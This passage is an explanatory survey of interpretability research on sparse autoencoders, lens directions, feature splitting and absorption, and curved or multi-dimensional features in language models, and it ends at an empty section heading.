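A larger dictionary would solve much of the problem if the errors consisted only of rare features the SAE had not yet learned. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found patterns in the errors that random noise would not show. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the variance in the error vector (the original activation minus the SAE's output), although this ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. For the size of the error, the figure was usually between 70% and 95%. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

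The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained features not yet learned. The part the formula could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers at a given level of sparsity. An SAE trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable latents, yet this part still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. It therefore probably contains structure that separate directions describe badly, such as features that lie on curves.

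Larger dictionaries also create problems. They can split one feature into many narrow latents, let a specific latent take over part of a general latent's role, and give different results from one training run to the next.

### Reconstruction and influence

SAEs and transcoders learn to reproduce activations, so training rewards them for capturing whatever varies most, whether or not it affects the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence that reproducing activations more accurately doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added one trained linear map to correct the result. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the activations much less accurately. Without the linear map, neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had also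 found.

Neurons and dictionary latents also overlap, although they are usually presented as rivals. In the later layers of many open transcoders, roughly half of all latent activity comes from latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, chose directions by their influence on what a model says. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the fact that a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token changes the final layer's stream at that token and all later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian describes these changes. The researchers averaged it over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

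J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the stream at the chosen layer. Multiplying J by the matrix W that turns the final stream into logits gives WJ, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "spider" is a direction, and moving h along it makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The averaging matters because a direction might promote "spider" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

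Researchers read an activation by multiplying it by WJ and using the highest-scoring tokens as its description. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scores highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Researchers test whether the model uses such a direction by swapping the strengths of two concepts and leaving the rest of the activation alone. In the earlier example of Smolensky's change of coordinates, this swap would change the neurons' activity from (4, 5) to (5, 4). When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

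They then compared these directions with the rest of a concept's representation. They computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector with a sum of 16 lens directions, which captured a median of only 6–7% of its variance, and treated what was left as the remainder. In the test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They counted a swap to a new item as successful if that item moved into the model's top five answers.

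A second experiment used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The vectors for the intermediate concepts came from prompts that implied those concepts in different ways, and 25 lens directions captured roughly 10–15% of the vectors' variance. A swap counted as a success only if it made the new answer the model's first choice.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unstated step |
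|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder acts mostly by changing the lens directions in later layers. In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the rates compare directions at equal strength, not at their natural strengths. It is also unsurprising that directions chosen for their influence on words affect which word the model says.

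The second experiment is better evidence that these directions take part in a computation, because the model never outputs the intermediate word. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8".

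*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* compares what the lens reads to a working memory and considers it a very important part of the model to understand. But the lens directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and in the first third of the layers their readings are mostly noise. Each direction also corresponds to a single token, so the basic method misses concepts that take several tokens to write.

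Some behaviours do not depend on the lens directions. Given a passage in Spanish, the model names García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Swapping the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" makes it name Victor Hugo instead, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in a way that the lens does not detect. SAEs capture more of the information that the lens misses. Only a small fraction of their latents align with the lens directions, and most of the others represent syntax and similar low-level information.

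## Whether sparse dictionaries find the network's own units

Researchers can label latents, steer with them and trace circuits through them, but none of this proves that latents are the parts the network itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stronger claim requires a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an SAE with a large enough dictionary might find such a set.

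### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace one general latent. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma 2 2B for tokens whose first letter is a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that latents with related themes in Llama 3.1 8B can also be hard to tell apart.

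Splitting may be harmless. If the network represents both a letter and its case, a large dictionary describes this structure in more detail than a small one. But an SAE can also split a feature that has no finer structure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reproduced this with artificial data in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Shi and colleagues describe the data as points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so a dictionary needs only two latents to identify a point's cluster. Even so, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

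Makelov and colleagues also found excessive splitting in GPT-2 small. Their prompts varied in which of two people the sentence named first. The SAE spread this binary feature over at least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

### Absorption

In absorption, the dictionary keeps a general latent, but that latent stays inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. A more specific latent represents the feature on those inputs. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can lower the sparsity penalty.

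Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" along the direction w₁ and the word "short" along w₂, where both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. "Short" starts with S, so the activation vector is w₁ + w₂ for "short", w₁ for other words that start with S, and 0 for everything else. An SAE has two latents, whose encoder and decoder vectors depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
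|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Latent 2 | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

If δ is 0, each feature has its own latent. The SAE reconstructs every input exactly, whatever the value of δ:

1. For other words that start with S, the activities are 1 and 0, so the output is w₁.
2. For "short", latent 1 has activity (w₁ − δw₂) · (w₁ + w₂) = 1 − δ, and latent 2 has activity 1.
3. The output for "short" is therefore (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

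The penalty does change. If "short" has probability p and other words that start with S have probability q, the average total activity is

p(2 − δ) + q.

This falls as δ rises. With p at 5% and q at 20%, it drops from 0.30 when δ is 0 to 0.25 when δ is 1. When δ is 1, latent 1 is inactive on "short" and latent 2 supplies both directions. Absorption also lowers Templeton and colleagues' penalty, which accounts for the length of each direction. Latent 2's direction grows to length √2, but the average penalty still falls from 0.30 to about 0.27.

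The proof compares SAEs within one family, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one feature occurred only with another. Absorption was partial when the dependent feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

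The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to detect words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier trained to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much in the classifier's direction.

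Ablating the "short" latent lowered the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. Ablating any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. When the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the "short" latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model's information about the first letter of "short" was therefore in a latent that a researcher would label only as "short".

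Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Average rates reached about 35% and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, although these figures depend on thresholds chosen by hand and cover only a spelling task. Because of absorption, an inactive latent is weak evidence that its feature is absent. Smaller dictionaries have the opposite problem, which Shi and colleagues call hedging, where the SAE merges correlated features into one latent. In the artificial data, each feature had its own direction, so absorption is evidence against the training method and not against directions as units.

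### Testing for missing and divisible latents

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already contained the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers replace the overlapping latents instead of adding to them.

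They applied this to SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents compared with the one with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by about 10%. Novel latents also appeared at each later doubling that Leask and colleagues examined, up to 12,288 latents.

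To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It used 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct 49,152 directions, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of their variance. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Some decompositions are stranger, such as the one for the Android operating system, which includes Californian cities.

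The sparsity penalty can explain why large dictionaries contain such combinations. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the distributed code uses two active units for each object, while the localist code uses one. If a dictionary is large enough to hold every combination, switching to the localist code can therefore lower the penalty, even though it represents no additional features.

Latents in a large dictionary are therefore often not atomic. But the meta-SAE decomposes the dictionary's weights, and Shi and colleagues note that the researchers did not test its components by intervening on the network. GPT-2 might still use the Einstein direction as a single unit.

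### Recovering known directions

A more direct test is to generate activations from known directions and check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them for each input. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

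When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK limits the number of active latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK limits the number across a whole batch of inputs. The researchers attribute TopK's higher recovery to its stricter limit, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct an input.

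In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs only 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, particularly for rare features.

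Real features are also correlated, unlike these random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data with correlations and hierarchies, and pairs each latent with at most one true direction when scoring recovery. Shi and colleagues report that some encoders reconstruct these data well by exploiting the interference between true directions, without recovering the directions. All these experiments assume that one-dimensional units exist, so failures to recover them again count against the method. TopK's near-perfect result shows that sparse dictionaries can find such units under favourable conditions.

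### Dictionaries with random directions

Real activations come without a list of true directions, so researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on Gemma 2 2B by restricting what an SAE could learn. They trained three kinds of control:

- The decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.
- The encoder directions stayed at their random starting values.
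- Each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above.

In the researchers' summary, the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In this test, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which passages activate it, so guessing would score 0.5. The controls scored 0.69 at detecting a concept from one latent, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. On editing facts, such as placing Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak, the controls scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

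The fully frozen SAEs did worse on some measures. For one SAE design, explained variance was 0.85 with ordinary training and 0.79 when the decoder could move slightly, but only 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. Freezing the decoder also lowered editing scores to about 0.6. It made no difference, however, to concept detection at one level of sparsity, where both versions scored 0.70. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

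The 0.8 limit also lets the third kind of control learn a lot about which directions to use. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

These results are mainly evidence against the measures. An SAE can get nearly the same interpretability score with directions that stay close to random ones, so a high score does not establish that training found the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment on SAEs.

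### A causal test on a known circuit

Makelov and colleagues used a stricter test based on a circuit in GPT-2 small that researchers had already studied in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". The circuit uses the repeated name, the other name, and which name comes first.

The researchers computed a vector for each value of each property by averaging the activations of prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. To change "Mary" to another name, they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the vector for the other name. More than 80% of the time, this edit led the model to the same prediction as replacing the whole activation. This circuit therefore has directions that support precise edits, whether or not an SAE finds them.

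They then tried to make the same edits by changing only two, four or six SAE latents. SAEs trained on this task's prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that the model should predict. SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse. The limit on the number of latents may explain why this test separated the two so clearly, since changing many random directions can reproduce almost any edit.

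This is evidence that training can find directions the model uses, but it applies to SAEs trained on one narrow task. SAEs trained on general web text did only about as well as the frozen ones, and changing their latents often had no detectable effect until 32 or more were changed. The researchers did not tune their SAEs extensively, so better training might narrow the gap.

They also found that an SAE can miss a feature because another is slightly stronger. The name to be predicted and the repeated name both affect where one attention head in the circuit attends, and ablating either has a similar effect on the output. The SAEs learned many latents for individual values of the name to be predicted but few for the repeated name, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers shortened the vectors for the name to be predicted, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name.

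### Differences between training runs

If SAEs found a unique set of units, the random starting weights should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

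The two runs shared only 30% of latents in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable directions that another run would find.

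Agreement between runs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity agreed more than TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between two runs with 3,072 latents each. But agreement does not establish that latents are correct, because every run could absorb the same features. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Google DeepMind used the same random seed for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its open collection, so similarities between them are not independent evidence.

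In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and looked for each latent of one run in the other 95. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and predicting the next token. Unstable latents were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them, but this still did much less damage than removing stable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as word fragments, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

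Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Their latents could still get high interpretability scores, but few reappeared across runs. The stable latents in the trained model therefore reflect something the model learned, which interpretability scores alone would not have shown.

### Subspaces that recur

Two runs can learn different directions that cover the same subspace. For example, one SAE might learn the three directions used earlier for French, dogs and chess, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. Another might learn the same triangle rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the second, so none would count as shared. But both sets can reconstruct any point in the plane.

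Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The main directions of the subspace covered by one run's unstable latents described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as their own. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that a run's starting weights and sparsity penalty will generally affect agreement on such subspaces less than agreement on single directions.

This instability can occur whether features are two-dimensional or one-dimensional. If a feature occupies a plane, no single pair of axes is correct, so different runs can choose different ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same instability in artificial data whose features were one-dimensional. They generated 100 directions in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared only about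 a quarter of the time. The SAEs reliably found the plane but did not identify the 20 directions inside it.

Instability is therefore consistent with features that need several dimensions and with one-dimensional features too crowded for an SAE to separate. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is also too large to be a single working part, since its effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's. The case against one-dimensional units requires evidence of particular features that no single direction can represent.

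Differences between runs are stronger evidence that no one SAE's dictionary is unique than that the network has no unique units of any kind, because about half the latents in GPT-2 were stable and the unstable ones had little effect. Stronger evidence against unique units would be two dictionaries that differ in their influential latents but predict the effects of interventions equally well. Korznikov and colleagues found a hint of this in their editing scores, where directions held close to random values did as well as freely trained ones. But unlike Makelov and colleagues' test, theirs did not limit edits to a few latents, and a stricter limit might have revealed a difference between the two dictionaries.

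## Subspaces and curved surfaces as parts

The days of the week are the best-studied candidate for a feature that no single direction can represent. If a model stored them along one direction, from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, Sunday and Monday would be further apart than any other two days, although they are neighbours. Placing the days around a circle keeps neighbours together, but a circle takes two dimensions, and neither coordinate is enough by itself. On a circle of radius 1 with Monday at angle 0, the horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and the vertical coordinate puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday.

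### Irreducible features

A plane can also hold two unrelated features, so researchers need a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes divides it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

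- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be.
- The parts are never active together, as in a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent coordinates or places most of it along a single direction. The days of the week, arranged on a circle, meet this definition. Knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven days, so no single direction accounts for most of them.

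Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. They grouped the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters of similar directions and scored each cluster. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. They found few other clusters they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

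### Adding days on a circle

A circle also makes it easy to add days. If the days are numbered from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), day a is at angle 360a/7 degrees, and adding b days means rotating by 360b/7 degrees. Saturday is at 257 degrees, and four days are 206 degrees. The total is 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is Wednesday. In coordinates, for a day at angle α and a rotation of β,

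cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The new horizontal coordinate depends on both of the old coordinates, so a model that adds this way needs the whole plane.

Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, although it has a weekday circle too. The researchers then intervened on the two larger models at the token for the day:

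1. They trained a linear probe to map the activation to the day's point on a circle.
2. They replaced that point with the point for another day.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation, so the plane carries the information about which day the prompt names. The result doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle.

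*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Moving it the other way made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently, although both correspond to September and would share a point on a circle of twelve months.

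The sum does lie on circles, but their periods are numbers like 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the addition. Each neuron adds a vector in the plane of one of these circles, and the vectors for a given period add up to one whose direction represents the sum. Ablating the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Neurons and subspaces are parts of the same mechanism, since the neurons compute the sum and the planes carry it. The result covers only one model.

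### The gaps between the days

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

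Steering around the circle in an early layer also changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually moved inwards along the spoke for one of them, instead of around the circle to a point between them.

These results make the weekdays weaker evidence for irreducible features. The seven spokes, where distance from the centre represents confidence, could also be seven overlapping directions, one for each day. Correlations between words can arrange such directions in a circle, as Prieto and colleagues found with months. But weekdays are discrete, so Gupta and colleagues leave open whether features that vary continuously, such as colour, behave differently.

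### Counting characters along a curve

Better evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict a break when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens instead of letters, so it must keep track of how many characters are on the line.

The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve. A single number is enough to give a position on the curve, but the curve itself extends through several dimensions, six of which capture 95% of its variance. A linear function of the activation still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a close linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

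Ablating the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of an activation that represented one count with the part for another changed whether the model broke the line before the word "aluminum".

The extra dimensions help the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product. If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 45 on a line of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 30 on a line of 90 would give 2,700, so a high product would not mean the line was nearly full.

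Suppose character counts and line widths lie on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character. If a head rotates every count forward by 10 degrees, the rotated count's dot product with the width is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar with a more complicated curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the matrices that determine one head's attention transform these vectors, a count just below the width has a cosine similarity of almost 1 with that width. The same matrices move the whole curve, so the head works for many line widths.

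One head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a curve that distinguishes these cases. The model then represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

Extra dimensions also make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. On a straight line with even spacing, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale their activations, which would squeeze the larger counts together. A curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths and still separate them.

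### How dictionaries represent curves

Sparse dictionaries describe the same counting mechanism in smaller pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and that together reconstruct the curve closely. The researchers first noticed the mechanism through such latents, but describing it that way takes many latents and connections instead of one rotation of the curve. They call this extra complexity a "complexity tax". The researchers found the simpler description partly because they knew which quantity to look for.

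Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, the ideal case, a few latents span the curve's subspace and the same ones are active all along it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

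Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed mostly dilution. Reconstruction of a curve kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the curve's dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Dilution could explain some of the differences between training runs, since two dictionaries can divide the same curve at different points. It could also explain why steering with a single latent can push an activation off the curve.

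It also makes curves harder to find. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. For three known features (colours, days and temperatures), Bhalla and colleagues separated the groups better by measuring which latents tend to be active together or exclude one another. They regard this as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

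### Searching for a chosen variable

Another approach is to start from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses and search for a subspace that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. This approach is based on the theory of causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if the network's states can be matched to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

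Geiger and colleagues introduced the standard search method, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. To find where a model stores the month named in a question, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm, such as "take the named month, take the number of months, and add them".
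2. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions, k. Start with k perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix R.
3. Run the model on an original prompt, such as "two months after April", and on a second prompt, such as "six months after October".
4. Replace the part of the original activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the second prompt.
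5. Work out what the algorithm would answer if only the month had changed. Two months after October is December.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to make "December" more likely, without changing the model's weights, and repeat with many pairs of prompts.

The replacement in step 4 is called an interchange intervention. If h₁ is the original activation and h₂ is the activation from the second prompt, the new activation is

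h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).

For example, let R be the single direction (0.6, 0.8), h₁ be (3, 4) and h₂ be (2, 1). The positions of h₁ and h₂ along R are 5 and 2, so the intervention adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8) to h₁ and gives (1.2, 1.6). The position along R is now 2, and the position perpendicular to R is still 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new prompt pairs on which the model gives the algorithm's answer. Feucht and colleagues used it to locate the addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the named month with more than 95% accuracy. Just after the MLP, accuracy was about 80 points lower, and a subspace for the answer had appeared. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the inputs.

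### Searching without a hypothesis

DAS can only find variables that a researcher has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole activation space into subspaces without naming any variables. It starts from the observation that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "a". A model can let the directions for such features overlap, because the features never interfere on the same input, and keep them perpendicular to the directions for features that occur alongside them. Each subspace then works like a variable, and the features in it are its possible values.

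Huang and Hahn count parts differently from Engels and colleagues. In a code with one direction for each breed of dog, only one breed is active at a time. This mutual exclusion makes the code reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, but it is Huang and Hahn's reason for treating all the breeds as one part.

The method learns a rotation of the activation space and splits the new coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. For example, a three-dimensional space might have three mutually exclusive features in the horizontal plane and two along the vertical axis. With the right split, the activations in the horizontal plane lie along three lines, so near neighbours are common. A split that puts a vertical and a horizontal axis in the same block mixes the two groups and spreads the points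 over a plane. The method also merges two blocks if they carry too much information about each other.

In a toy model with 40 features in two groups and only 12 dimensions, Huang and Hahn's method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly from the activations. For GPT-2 small, they designed five tests around circuits from earlier research. In each test, they changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous token, and patched one subspace at a time. If a subspace acts as the variable for that information, patching it alone should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it.

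The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation. These averages include scores adjusted for the size and variance of each subspace, since a large subspace could have most of the effect just by containing most of the activation. The method often gathers a variable into one subspace, but without these adjustments the best baseline scored higher on two of the five tests.

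### The subspace illusion

Patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour as predicted even if the model does not normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on every normal prompt, so its pathway is dormant. Let the activation be (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B.

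Patching the whole activation from A into B gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, because the second coordinate is still 0. If a researcher instead patches only along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the output changes. The positions along this direction are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to B's activation, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate now has a value that neither prompt produces. The direction seems to carry the variable because it combines a coordinate that correlates with the variable and a coordinate that affects the output.

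DAS can find such directions because it searches for any direction that produces the right answer. MLPs are especially vulnerable to this problem. If an MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its output matrix must discard at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space. This leaves many directions that correlate with a variable but have no effect on the MLP's output.

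Makelov and colleagues found an example of the illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task of predicting "Mary" after "John gave a book to". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching one direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. Earlier work on the circuit had also found that this MLP contributes very little. The researchers found another direction elsewhere in the model that carries the order of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

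In 2024, Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*. This is hard to settle because we can also describe the example above with the axes (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The position along each axis is then 0.71 on prompt A and −0.71 on prompt B, so both axes carry the variable, but their effects on the output always cancel. On this description, the patch reveals one of two real parts that normally balance each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this equivalent view but think it implausible that so many MLPs contain pairs that cancel perfectly.

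Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole activation is a useful but inconclusive check, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. Checking that the edit is small is not enough either, because an interchange along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing all of it would.

### How flexible a part may be

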